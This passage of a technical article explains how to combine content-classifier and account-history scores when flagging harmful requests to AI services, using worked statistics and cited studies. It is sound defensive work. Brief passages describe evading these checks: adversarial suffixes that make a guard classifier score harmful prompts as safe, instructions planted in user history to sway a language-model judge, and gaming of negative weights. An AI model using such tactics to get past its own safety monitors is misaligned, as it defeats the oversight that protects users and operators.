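Suppose a request has a content ratio of 60, its account has a ratio of 20, and the prevalence is 0.1%. The content score alone gives odds of 60 to 999, or a probability of 5.7%, and the account score alone gives 2.0%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 3.8%, which is lower than the content score gives alone, even though the account score is also evidence of harm. If the scores are independent within each class, the ratios multiply to 1,200, giving odds of 1,200 to 999, or a probability of 54.6%.

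The same rule can be applied as a content threshold that varies by account. To flag requests that are at least 50% likely to be harmful, the operator needs a joint ratio of at least 999. The content ratio must then reach 999 for an unremarkable account with a ratio of 1, about 50 for the account with a ratio of 20, and about 20,000 for a long-trusted account with a ratio of 0.05.

Independence is a strong assumption, and an account score built from earlier content flags is likely to violate it. When two scores share errors, the sum counts the shared part twice, so 54.6% is too high.

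### Eight rules

The table lists the common fixed rules. In the formulas, $p$ is a calibrated probability, $L$ a likelihood ratio, $R$ a percentile rank and $t$ a threshold, with subscripts $c$ for content and $u$ for the user's account.

| Rule | Formula | Main assumption | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $(p_c + p_u)/2$ | Both scores are noisy estimates of the same probability | Two similar classifiers |
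| Weighted average | $w\,p_c + (1-w)\,p_u$ | The same, with one score more reliable | One classifier is known to be better |
| Rank average | $(R_c + R_u)/2$ | Equal ranks are equal evidence | No labels for calibration |
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios | $\ln L_c + \ln L_u$ | Scores are independent within each class | Calibrated scores from different information |
| Maximum | $\max(p_c, p_u)$ | The lower score adds nothing | Each classifier covers a different harm |
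| OR | Flag if $p_c \ge t_c$ or $p_u \ge t_u$ | Either flag is enough evidence alone | Misses are very costly |
| AND | Flag if $p_c \ge t_c$ and $p_u \ge t_u$ | Harmful cases raise both scores | False alarms are very costly |
| Cascade | Compute the second score only if the first reaches $t_1$ | The first stage rarely misses | The second stage is expensive |

### When averaging is good enough

An average can put cases in the wrong order, which is worse than giving a probability that is too low. Suppose a second request has a content ratio of 100 and comes from an unremarkable account. Its content probability is 9.1% and its account probability is 0.1%, so its average is 4.6%, higher than the 3.8% for the request above. But its combined probability is only 9.1%, compared with 54.6% for the request above. A reviewer working down a list sorted by average would reach the less suspicious request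 first.

A related problem arises in forecasting, where a weighted average of two different calibrated density forecasts is itself uncalibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a proof of this, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, explains that the average becomes under-confident as the forecasts disagree more. But averaging can improve calibration if the individual forecasts are overconfident, as may well be the case for two guard models that judge the same text.

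Older evidence also favours averages. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) derived the product rule, which multiplies probabilities and so corresponds to adding logarithms, by assuming independence within each class. They derived the sum rule, which is an average when the classes are equally common, by also assuming that no classifier's evidence moves the probability far from its starting point. A content ratio of 60 fits that assumption poorly, but the sum rule still did better in both of their experiments.

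| Method | Error in verifying identity | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 1.4% | 94.8% |
| Sum | 0.7% | 98.1% |
| Product | 1.4% | 84.7% |
| Maximum | 12.2% | 93.9% |

The first experiment combined a frontal view of the face, a profile and a voice. It included only 37 genuine attempts, so one wrongly rejected person is 2.7% of the total, and the gap between 0.7% and 1.4% means little. The difference in the digit test, which had 2,213 samples, is convincing.

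The product rule failed on digits because a single estimate of zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other classifiers estimate. For one handwritten 1, two of the four classifiers gave the correct digit a probability of 1.00, a third gave it 0.17, and the fourth gave it 0.00. The product is zero, while the average is 0.54. Kittler and colleagues also show mathematically that multiplying estimates amplifies errors in small probabilities, while adding estimates dampens them.

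This warning about badly estimated probabilities applies directly to a guard whose scores are all 0 or 1. A practical response is to keep summing the log-likelihood ratios but limit each likelihood ratio to a range that the calibration data can support, such as 1/50 to 500. With that limit, a clean account history can't cancel out a blatant request for malware. If an operator can't calibrate the scores at all, averaging them is safer.

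Rank averaging also works without calibration. The operator replaces each score with its percentile in recent traffic and averages the two percentiles, so the scores can be on different scales and no labels are needed. This works poorly at the top of the range, where rare harms are. A request in the top 0.01% for content, from an account at the 50th percentile, averages 75. A request at the 87th percentile on both scores averages 87 and ranks higher, although 13% of all traffic scores at least that high on each. The operator can correct this by multiplying the shares of traffic above each score and treating a smaller product as more suspicious. The first request then gets 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, and the second gets 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.017.

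### Maximum, OR and AND

The maximum takes the higher of two calibrated probabilities, so the request in the worked example gets 5.7% and the account evidence has no effect. Flagging on the maximum is the same as an OR rule with one shared probability threshold. This makes sense when the classifiers detect different things, such as dangerous instructions and stolen accounts. However, one badly scaled classifier can dominate the result, and in the identity experiment the maximum did no better than the weakest of the three classifiers.

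OR and AND need only a yes or no from each classifier. If the answers are independent within each class, with recalls $r_1$ and $r_2$ and false-positive rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, then:

- OR has a recall of $r_1 + r_2 - r_1r_2$ and a false-positive rate of $f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2$.
- AND has a recall of $r_1r_2$ and a false-positive rate of $f_1f_2$.

Suppose each classifier has 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.1% of a million requests are harmful.

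| Rule | Recall | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 70% | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| OR | 91% | 910 | 19,880 | 4.4% |
| AND | 49% | 490 | 100 | 83% |

The increase to 83% comes with much lower recall, so the next table compares the rules at equal recall. It assumes that both classifiers' scores follow bell curves of equal width in each class, and that OR and AND use the same threshold for both classifiers.

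| Rule | Precision at 91% recall | Precision at 49% recall |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 1.4% | 20% |
| OR | 4.4% | 44% |
| AND | 5.8% | 83% |
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios | 20% | 95% |

Every combination beats the single classifier at both levels. AND beats OR at 91% recall, where its thresholds are low enough for each classifier to catch 95% of harmful cases. The sum does much better than either, because OR and AND ignore how far each score is from its threshold. A request that scores just below both thresholds is quite suspicious, but OR treats it the same as one with both scores near zero.

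Barreno and colleagues prove that OR and AND are both among the optimal rules for combining yes-or-no classifiers that are independent within each class. If the classifiers are not independent, both rules can be suboptimal. In one of their examples, a case that only the first classifier flags is more likely to be harmful than a case that both flag, so the best rule treats the second classifier's flag as evidence that the case is harmless.

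The tables are also based on two equally good classifiers, but account scores are often much weaker than content scores. Suppose the account rule flags 40% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, like the rule for week-old accounts. Combining it with the same content classifier using OR gives 82% recall and 2.7% precision. With a lower threshold, the content classifier alone could reach 82% recall at 3.0% precision, so the OR rule makes the system slightly worse. Adding log-likelihood ratios from the same two sources instead gives 5.3% precision, so whether the weak account evidence helps or hurts here depends only on the rule.

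Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* shows that adding a weak identity test to a strong one can increase errors. In its example, the weak test wrongly accepts 1 in 100 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine users, while the strong test has both rates at 1 in 1,000. Over 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. Combining the tests produces 1,100 errors, whether the rule accepts people who pass either test (OR) or only those who pass both (AND). An OR rule reduces total errors only if the operator makes the weak test much stricter, with a false-acceptance rate below twice the strong test's error rate. Similarly, an account flag should trigger action by itself only at a very strict threshold.

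One experiment shows how easily a report on an OR rule can leave out the rule's downside. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, mainly studied how to detect changes in a safety classifier's inputs. One part concerned attackers who add a computer-optimized string to a harmful prompt so that the classifier scores it as safe. Leong collected 49 such prompts and compared the fooled classifier's scores with those of classifiers the attack had not targeted. A large disagreement raised an alarm.

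The best single comparison detected 46 of the 49 prompts. An OR rule over two comparisons detected 48, and a third comparison added none. Leong warns that the false-positive rate was not held fixed. Each comparison had its own threshold, set at the 95th percentile of disagreement on clean inputs, for a false-positive rate of about 5%. If the false positives are independent, the combined rate is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, for two comparisons and 14.3% for three. If they aren't, the rate for two could be from 5% to 10%.

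So the two extra detections may have come with almost twice as many false alarms. A fair test would tighten both thresholds, for example to a 2.5% false-alarm rate each, to keep the pair's combined rate at or below 5%. Leong didn't do this and describes the reported detection rates as an upper bound. The methods differed by only two prompts, so the gain could easily disappear. All the classifiers also judged the same text, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of adding account information.

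### Cascades

A cascade computes the second score only for cases that the first classifier passes on. The main benefit is efficiency, which Kittler and colleagues also give as the reason for such multistage designs. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the first stage passes on 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The second stage then scores only 50,900 requests. If it catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives, total recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. An operator who needs 90% has to loosen the first stage or raise the second stage's recall to 94.7%.

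If each stage gives only a yes or no, the cascade is an AND rule that takes less computation. It can do better if the second stage adds its log-likelihood ratio to the first stage's, because it then loses only the cases that the first stage dropped. The order of the stages also matters. The operator can compute account scores once and reuse them for many requests, but a cascade that starts with them never examines the content of a harmful request from an account with a clean record. A cascade that starts with content misses harmful requests that look entirely ordinary.

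Some cascades pass on only the cases where the first classifier is uncertain and accept its decision on the rest, so they depend heavily on calibration. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a policy that decides automatically above a confidence threshold and sends everything else to a person or a stronger model. A version trained without the paper's calibration step was accurate on the cases it decided, but it decided a much smaller share of all cases, which would have left more work for reviewers. Confident mistakes are more dangerous. The injection detector in *From Detection to Decision* gave the attacks it missed an average probability of 1.1%, so a cascade that reviews only scores between, for example, 20% and 80% would let most of those attacks through without running the second classifier.

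## Training a model to combine the scores

Adding the two log-likelihood ratios gives both scores full weight, which is right only if the scores are independent within each class. An account score built partly from earlier content flags won't be independent of the content score. An operator with enough labelled cases can use them to learn how much weight to give each score. The standard method is *stacking*, which trains a second model to compute the final score from the classifiers' scores.

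Wolpert (1992) introduced the idea in *Stacked Generalization*. The method holds out one training example, trains each first-stage model on the rest, and uses each to predict the answer for that example. If two models predict 0.8 and 0.3 and the right answer is 1, the combining model gets a training example with inputs 0.8 and 0.3 and output 1. Repeating this for every example produces a full training set for the combining model.

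Wolpert notes that picking the best single model by cross-validation is a special case of stacking, in which one model gets all the weight. Stacking can therefore give a worthless account score no weight. Wolpert recommends some form of stacking for almost any real problem, but says a single model will sometimes do better. That exception matters for rare harms, because a second model trained on few harmful cases can easily learn the wrong weights.

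### The formula

For two scores, the second model can be a logistic regression with three numbers to fit. Write $x_c = \ln L_c$ for the content score's log-likelihood ratio and $x_u = \ln L_u$ for the account's. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_c x_c + w_u x_u$$

If $b$ is the log of the prevalence odds and both weights are 1, this is the sum rule. A weight below 1 discounts a score that partly repeats information in the other.

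In the running example, the content ratio is 60, the account ratio is 20 and the prevalence is 0.1%, so the sum rule gives a 54.6% probability of harm. Suppose the fitted weight on content is 1 but the weight on the account is only 0.6, because the scores overlap. The account then multiplies the odds by $20^{0.6}$, or about 6, instead of 20. The combined ratio is 362, so the odds are 362 to 999 and the probability is 26.6%, compared with 5.7% from the content score alone.

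The inputs should be scores rather than yes-or-no flags. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* found that stacking works best when the second model receives the first models' confidence as well as their predicted classes.

### The procedure, step by step

Wolpert's version retrains every model once per example, which is far too slow for large models, so most people now leave out a fifth or a tenth of the data at a time. For content and account scores, the data also have to be split by account and by time:

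1. Assign accounts at random to four groups, for training, calibration, threshold-setting and the final test. Keep accounts that share a device or a payment card in the same group. Use each group's requests from a different period, such as January to June for training, then July, August and September for the others.
2. Split the training accounts into five folds. Train both classifiers on four folds and score the requests in the fifth, then repeat until every fold has scores. These are *out-of-fold* scores: each comes from a model that never saw the request or its account.
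3. Convert the out-of-fold scores to log-likelihood ratios and fit the logistic model to them.
4. Retrain both classifiers on all the training accounts, and use these versions from here on.
5. Run the whole system on the calibration group and calibrate its output.
6. On the threshold group, find the highest threshold that reaches the chosen recall, such as 90%.
7. Measure precision and recall once, on the test group.

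The operator can skip the folds for a content classifier that was never trained on the operator's data, such as a ready-made guard model, because all the classifier's scores are already out-of-fold.

Assigning accounts to groups before applying the dates keeps established accounts in the later groups. If the operator split by date alone and then removed every account that appeared in an earlier group, the later groups would contain only new accounts, which have hardly any history to score. However, assigning accounts first leaves a lot of data unused. If the training group contains 60% of accounts and covers six of the nine months, the second model learns from about 40% of the labelled requests.

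The account score must also use only what the operator knew when the request arrived. If it counts a ban that came a week later, the score includes information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

How much the splits matter depends on the data. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined a popular set of tweets in which one user had written 44% of the sexist tweets and another had written 96% of the racist ones. They calculated that a program that merely recognized those two people would score 87% on F1. They then retested a published two-stage system with each user's tweets kept entirely in training or entirely in testing. Its F1 averaged over the classes was 43.9%, compared with 73.1% when tweets from the same user could appear in both. (The lower figure treats sexist and racist tweets as one class, so the comparison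 is rough.)

Few datasets are that lopsided. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how various shortcuts affect reported results. On a dataset of clicks on advertisements, letting the same advertisement appear in both training and test data raised AUC by only about 0.01. Ignoring time order raised AUC by an average of 0.023 across 14 datasets with real timestamps, although it raised AUC in only 57% of them. The largest effect, for credit card fraud, was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions but only 0.013 on the full 284,000. People who commit abuse, like those who commit fraud, change their methods, so an operator with a small dataset should probably worry about time order.

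The same design appears in medicine, where one person can contribute many scans. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) splits its heart videos by patient for the final test and fits the second model only on out-of-fold scores.

### What goes wrong without out-of-fold scores

If both classifiers are trained on all the training data and the second model is fit to their scores on that same data, each classifier has already seen the labels of the cases it is scoring. Sharmila and Tiwari (2026), in *A Leakage-Free Stacked Ensemble Method for Multiclass Classification*, formally describe how this ties the scores more closely to the labels in the training data than in new data, so the second model relies on a connection that weakens on new data.

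The damage is worst when one classifier memorizes more than the other. Suppose the user-context classifier is a large set of decision trees that has memorized its training accounts, and the content classifier is a ready-made model. On the training data, the user-context score separates harmful from harmless cases almost perfectly, so the second model might give it a weight of 3 and the content score a weight of 0.1.

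Suppose a request with a content ratio of 1,000 comes from an account with a ratio of 0.5, slightly safer than average. The content classifier alone would give the request a 50% probability of harm, and weights of 1 and 0.6 would give it 40%. The leaked weights give it 0.02%, so the ensemble misses a blatant request.

*AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020), which describes a tool that builds stacked models automatically, warns about the same problem and adds that the second model receives a different range of scores in use than in training, since a classifier is usually more confident about cases it has seen. Out-of-fold scores seem to be an adequate remedy. Roth expected even out-of-fold stacking to leak a little but found no inflation in the measured AUC, which was, if anything, slightly too low.

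A related leak in the hate-speech system, in which test labels reached the first stage, inflated the reported F1 by 20 points. That stage, a neural network, learned numerical representations of words from all the labelled tweets, including those in the test set. The second stage, a set of decision trees, used those representations to classify the tweets. When Arango and colleagues limited the first stage to the training tweets, F1 fell from 93.1% to the 73.1% mentioned above. Reusing training scores is a different mistake, so the 20-point drop doesn't show how much the wrong weights would worsen an operator's results.

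Labels can also leak through links between accounts. If a classifier learns from one account's label and then scores that account's neighbours, the neighbours' scores partly reflect that label. *A Robust Stacking Framework for Training Deep Graph Models* (2022) addresses label leakage in networks by training the second model only on predictions for held-out members of the network. Keeping linked accounts in the same fold is a further precaution.

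### When the account should change what the content score means

In the formula above, an account with a ratio of 20 multiplies the odds of harm by 6 whatever the request is. That can decide the case when the request's odds are 1 to 10, but it makes no practical difference when they are 1 to 1,000,000. The formula can therefore treat a network scan differently for a trusted firm and a suspicious new account, while treating a request for a poem the same for both. This is enough for many cases where the decision depends on who is asking.

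The formula fails when the content score is more reliable for some accounts than for others. The content classifier wrongly flags half of the harmless requests from the security teachers in the section on account scores. Suppose it also flags 1% of harmless requests from everyone else, and 70% of harmful requests from any account. A flag then multiplies the odds of harm by 70 for an ordinary account but only by 1.4 for a teacher. The two-score formula has a single weight for content, so it can't represent both effects.

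An *interaction term* lets the weight on one input depend on another. The general form multiplies the two scores:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_c x_c + w_u x_u + w_{cu}\,x_c x_u$$

The weight on the content score is now $w_c + w_{cu}x_u$, which varies with the account. But multiplying two log ratios has an awkward side effect, because two negative numbers have a positive product. If $w_{cu}$ is 0.1, a very innocent request (ratio 0.05) from a very trusted account (ratio 0.05) has its odds of harm multiplied by about 2.5 by the interaction term. A safer version replaces $x_u$ in the product with something that can't be negative, such as a marker $z$ that is 1 for accounts that do security work and 0 for all others:

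$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_c x_c + w_u x_u + w_z z + w_{cz}\,x_c z$$

For the teachers, $w_{cz}$ would be strongly negative, so a flag would count for little.

The amount of history is another good candidate for $z$, although it would multiply the account score. An account score based on three conversations deserves less trust than one based on 3,000. *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking* (Sill, Takacs and colleagues, 2009) used this idea in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how customers would rate films. It combined 119 models and let each model's weight depend on 24 facts, such as how many films the customer had already rated.

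| How the second model used the 24 facts | Typical error, in stars |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.8699 |
| As extra inputs, without interactions | 0.8686 |
| As interactions with each model's prediction | 0.8675 |

The interactions produced about half of the total improvement, but that total was only 0.3%, measured on about 1.4 million ratings. An operator with 200 confirmed harmful requests could not detect a gain that small. *The NN-Stacking* (2019) uses a neural network to set the weights for each case, which takes still more data. An operator with few harmful cases should add an interaction only with a specific reason to expect a large effect, as with the teachers.

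### Few harmful cases and missing histories

Even the plain formula is hard to fit when harm is rare, because the number of harmful cases limits the precision of the weights, however many harmless cases there are. If the account's log ratio has a standard deviation of 1 among harmful requests, its weight has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of harmful cases, and the error is larger when the two scores are correlated. With 50 harmful cases, a fitted weight of 0.6 is compatible with true weights from about 0.3 to 0.9. In the running example, the probability of harm could then be between 13% and 47%.

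Limiting the weights reduces this noise. *What is to be gained by ensemble models* (2024), a study of chemical measurements, lists the two standard choices: forbidding negative weights, or adding a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Forbidding negative weights stops the model from rating an account as safer because it has more past flags. Such a rating can be correct, as in the example from Barreno and colleagues where a second flag was evidence of harmlessness, but with 50 harmful cases it is much more likely to be noise.

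Pulling the weights towards zero makes less sense here, since zero means ignoring the evidence. Because the inputs are log-likelihood ratios, the operator already has a reasonable starting point, which is the sum rule with some discount for overlap. The penalty can pull the weights towards that instead:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\left[(w_c - 1)^2 + (w_u - 0.5)^2\right]$$

With very little data, the system behaves like a fixed rule with weights of 1 and 0.5. As labelled cases accumulate, the data have more influence on the weights. The constant $\lambda$ controls how fast that influence grows, and the operator can choose it by cross-validation within the training accounts. With only a dozen or so harmful cases, it's probably best to fix $w_c$ at 1 and fit only $w_u$, between 0 and 1.

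New accounts have no history to score, and the operator has to put something in the formula for them. Entering the lowest possible account score treats a stranger as the most trusted kind of customer. Entering $x_u = 0$ treats the stranger as average, which is also wrong if abusers often use fresh accounts. A better solution is an indicator $m$ that is 1 when the history is missing:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_c x_c + w_u(1-m)x_u + w_m m$$

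The model now learns from the data how suspicious a missing history is. If accounts without a history are 20 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, and this is unrelated to the content score, $w_m$ will be close to $\ln 20$, or 3.0. A history can also be missing because a customer's contract forbids keeping records or because a database lookup timed out. Neither is evidence of intent, so these cases need their own indicator or a zero.

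### One model for everything

Stacking reduces each source of evidence to one score before combining the scores. The alternative is *feature-level* combination, in which a single model gets all the raw inputs, such as a numerical representation of the text together with the account's age, payment records and links. This model can learn patterns that the two scores lose, for instance that a particular phrase is alarming only when it comes from a week-old account.

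In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) compared feature-level and score-level combination for posts that pair text with an image. They tested every combination of five image models, five text models and three kinds of classifier on three datasets with 56,498 examples in total. The stacked versions used out-of-fold scores. Their main measure was macro-precision, the average of the precision for each class. Feature-level combination averaged 76.0% and score-level combination 74.2%, so they recommend the feature-level approach as the default.

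Their more detailed results suggest a different reading. This table averages the three datasets:

| Type of classifier | Feature-level | Score-level |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 77.0% | 76.1% |
| Random forest | 75.5% | 69.6% |

Nearly all of the feature-level approach's advantage comes from random forests, which Sharma and Patil advise against. With logistic regression, stacking did better on all three datasets. The best version of each approach reached 77.0%, so with a suitable classifier, the choice between the two approaches made almost no difference.

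This is still indirect evidence for combining content and account scores. The study had no account data, and it didn't compare precision at the same recall. It also had at least 8,800 labelled training examples per dataset, which favours feature-level models because they have many more parameters to fit. A team with 200 harmful cases would probably see a larger advantage for stacking.

The second model can also take both the two scores and the raw inputs. In *Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings*, Cécillon, Labatut and Dufour (2025) tried all three arrangements on 2,545 messages from a French-language online game, combining the text with a map of who was talking to whom. The best combination had an F1 of 87.1%, compared with 81.0% for text alone and 80.6% for the map alone.

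### A language model that reads the history

A third option is to put the account's history and the new request into a prompt as text and ask a language model for a verdict. The table compares the three options in practical terms.

| | Stacking | One model on all features | Language model reading the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Perhaps a few hundred cases with both scores | Often thousands of cases with text and account records together | None to start, but enough to set a threshold |
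| Missing history | An indicator with its own weight | Depends on how the training data recorded gaps | The prompt can mention it, with uncertain effect |
| Changing the content classifier | Rescore old cases and refit three numbers | Retrain the whole model | Recheck the threshold after any change to the model or prompt |
| Explanation | The exact contribution of each score | An estimate of each feature's influence | Written reasons, which may not be the real ones |
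| Audit | Rerun with the account's contribution removed | Retrain without the account features | Rerun without the history |

Stacking and feature-level models differ more in their data needs than the table shows. A content classifier can learn from 100,000 labelled prompts that have no account information, and stacking can use that classifier unchanged. A feature-level model can't easily use those prompts because it also needs account features.

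*A Quality-Guided Mixture of Score-Fusion Experts Framework for Human Recognition* (2025) lists tolerance of missing inputs as an advantage of combining scores. Sharma and Patil's results only partly support this. They removed the images from the test data in a dataset of AI-generated news and measured the loss for logistic regression.

| Inputs to the final model | Fall in AUC, in points | Fall in macro-precision, in points |
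|---|---|---|
| All features | 14.2 | 14.6 |
| Raw scores | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| Probabilities | 9.2 | 43.6 |

Both stacked versions still ranked cases better than the feature-level model. But the version that used probabilities lost nearly half of its precision, presumably because the missing input shifted its scores and left the threshold in the wrong place. An operator should therefore test the system with the account score switched off, because a database failure could make that score unavailable.

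Stacking is clearly easier to explain and audit. In the running example, the log-odds of harm start at −6.9 because harm is rare. The content score adds 4.1 and the account score adds 1.8, for a total of −1.0, or a probability of 26.6%. Someone handling an appeal can see that the probability would be 5.7% without the account's history. The operator can also count how many flags depend on account evidence and check whether those flags fall mainly on new customers. However, this breakdown doesn't show how each classifier produced its score, and the account's 1.8 may be hard to explain.

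A language model can detect signals that no one thought to turn into a feature, such as a remark last month that changes the meaning of today's request, but it may be poor at weighing them. In the Meta study of hijacked advertising accounts, rules learned from labelled cases matched the truth better than the agent's own verdict on the same evidence. Users also write part of the history themselves, so they can include instructions meant to sway the verdict. A sensible compromise is to have the language model answer a few fixed questions about the history, such as whether the user has said who owns the network, and to use a small fitted model to weight the answers.

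## When a combination can beat the best single classifier

The possible gain from adding an account score depends on how well that score works alone and how much its mistakes overlap with the content classifier's. If both scores follow bell curves, a short calculation gives the exact gain. Real scores don't follow bell curves so neatly, but the calculation still explains why some combinations do worse than the content classifier alone.

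### Two scores that follow bell curves

If each score is rescaled so that harmless cases average 0 and the standard deviation within each class is 1, harmful cases average $d_1$ on the content score and $d_2$ on the account score. These *separations* measure how well each score works alone. A separation of 3 corresponds to an AUC of 0.983, and a separation of 1 to an AUC of 0.76. The *conditional correlation* $r$ is the correlation between the two scores among cases of the same true class, and we assume it is the same in both classes.

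If $r$ is zero, the two scores' log-likelihood ratios add. A bell-curve score $x$ with separation $d$ has a log-likelihood ratio of $dx - d^2/2$, so the best combination is $d_1x_1 + d_2x_2$, and its separation is $\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}$.

If $r$ isn't zero, first remove the part of the account score that the content score already predicts. The remainder, $x_2 - r x_1$, is uncorrelated with the content score within each class. Its average is $d_2 - r d_1$ higher among harmful cases, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Adding the squared separations gives

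$$D^2 = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - r d_1)^2}{1-r^2} = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2 r d_1 d_2}{1-r^2}$$

The best weights are proportional to $d_1 - r d_2$ for content and $d_2 - r d_1$ for the account. *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance* (Bansal and Pepe, 2011) uses the same weights to combine medical tests.

An equal average of the two rescaled scores has a separation of

$$\frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}$$

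because the sum of the scores has a separation of $d_1 + d_2$ before rescaling and a variance of $2(1+r)$.

A threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the harmful average gives 90% recall. For a separation of $D$, the false-positive rate is then the share of a standard bell curve above $D - 1.28$. The table shows the resulting precision for a strong content score ($d_1 = 3$) and a weak, uncorrelated account score ($d_2 = 1$), with 1,000 harmful cases among 100,000.

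| Rule | Separation | False alarms | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account score alone | 1.00 | 60,500 | 1.5% |
| Content score alone | 3.00 | 4,240 | 17.5% |
| Equal average | 2.83 | 6,030 | 13.0% |
| Best weighting (3 to 1) | 3.16 | 2,970 | 23.3% |

The account score is nearly useless alone, but adding it to the content score with the right weight removes 30% of the content classifier's false alarms. Giving the two scores equal weight increases false alarms by 42%. Any weight between 0 and 0.75 times the content score's weight would have reduced false alarms, so the operator doesn't need to find the exact best value.

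These gains can still be small. Bansal and Pepe started from a blood test that detects 18.3% of ovarian cancers two years early at a 5% false-positive rate. In their model, adding an uncorrelated test with an AUC of 0.6 raises the detection rate to only 20.6%. Adding one as good as the original, with an AUC of 0.7, raises it to 27.6%.

### When the account score adds nothing

The second term in the formula for $D^2$ is zero when $r = d_2/d_1$, which is a correlation of one third for separations of 3 and 1. At that correlation, the account score still distinguishes harmful from harmless cases on its own, but it adds no information beyond the content score.

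Above that correlation, the best weight on the account score is negative. Among cases with the same content score, the average account score of harmful cases minus that of harmless cases is $d_2 - r d_1$. At $r = 0.6$ this difference is −0.8, so for a given content score, a higher account score is evidence that the case is harmless.

This can happen when the content classifier reacts to security jargon and the account score counts earlier content flags. Jargon then raises both scores for the security teachers in the earlier example. If a request scores high and the account already has many flags, jargon may explain both, but it is a less likely explanation for the high score if the account has no flags.

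In the next table, the separations stay at 3 and 1, and only the correlation changes. The content score alone has 17.5% precision in every row.

| Correlation $r$ | Equal average | Sum of log-likelihood ratios | Best weighting | Best account weight, with content at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0% | 23.3% | 23.3% | +0.33 |
| 0.33 | 7.0% | 14.4% | 17.5% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5.1% | 10.6% | 23.3% | −0.33 |

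Adding the log-likelihood ratios of the content and account scores is the best rule when the scores are independent, but it performs worse than the content score alone once their correlation exceeds about 0.19. The correlation could easily be higher than that if the account score draws on past content flags, which is the main reason to discount such a score.

Bansal and Pepe found the same U-shape. As the correlation between two tests rises, the gain from adding a weak second test falls to zero and then grows again. In simulations with 250 patients and 250 healthy people, pairs of good, uncorrelated tests reached AUCs of about 0.77. Three pairs with a weak second test did better, with AUCs from 0.817 to 0.944. In each, the second test had an AUC of 0.6 or less by itself but a correlation of 0.95 with the first.

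Operators should be wary of pursuing that gain. A negative weight is hard to defend in an appeal, and abusers who discovered it could collect mild flags on purpose to lower their combined score. The gain also depends on the correlation staying stable. If an operator fits the weight of −0.33 at $r = 0.6$ and the correlation later falls to 0.2, precision at 90% recall drops to 10.4%.

The same problem arises when combining forecasts. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the matching condition for two forecasts, in which the less accurate one gets a negative weight once the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. The paper's method allows only non-negative weights that sum to one. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 1999) reports that Leo Breiman found non-negative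 weights crucial for making stacked regressions more accurate than the best single predictor.

### Two equally strong scores

If the account score is as good as the content score, with both separations at 3, the best weights are equal and the formula simplifies to $D^2 = 2d^2/(1+r)$.

| Scores | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|
| One score alone | 17.5% |
| Two equally strong scores, $r = 0$ | 85.6% |
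| Two equally strong scores, $r = 0.8$ | 23.3% |

The last figure is the same as for the weak, uncorrelated account score in the first example. A second excellent classifier that shares most of the first one's errors therefore helps no more than a poor one whose errors are unrelated.

Adding still more correlated classifiers doesn't help much. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of members in an average of $J$ equally reliable scores:

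$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)r}$$

At $r = 0.8$, two classifiers are equivalent to 1.11 independent ones, and ten to 1.22. Adding more can never bring the total above 1.25, which limits precision to 32% in the bell-curve model. Adding one uncorrelated account score with a separation of 1.5 (an AUC of about 0.86) to a single classifier would achieve the same precision.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove a similar limit for language models that answer yes or no. They assume that all the models are equally accurate and that a shared factor, such as the difficulty of the question, makes their errors correlated. If each model is right 80% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.5, combining an unlimited number of them still gives the wrong answer to 11.7% of questions. In the network-scan example, not knowing who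 is asking is such a shared factor.

In real forecasts, the gain from combining models can almost disappear. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined an ensemble of 28 models that predict the spread of infectious disease. The ensemble's error was 66% of a simple baseline's, and the best single model's was 67%. If the models had been equally skilled and their errors independent, the ensemble could have removed about 97% of the baseline's error instead of 34%.

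### Better than the average member

The best-known theorem about ensembles is weaker than people often assume. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved it for weighted averages whose weights are positive and sum to one. If member $i$ predicts $p_i$ with weight $w_i$, the ensemble predicts $\bar p$, and the truth is $y$, then

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \sum_i w_i (p_i - y)^2 - \sum_i w_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

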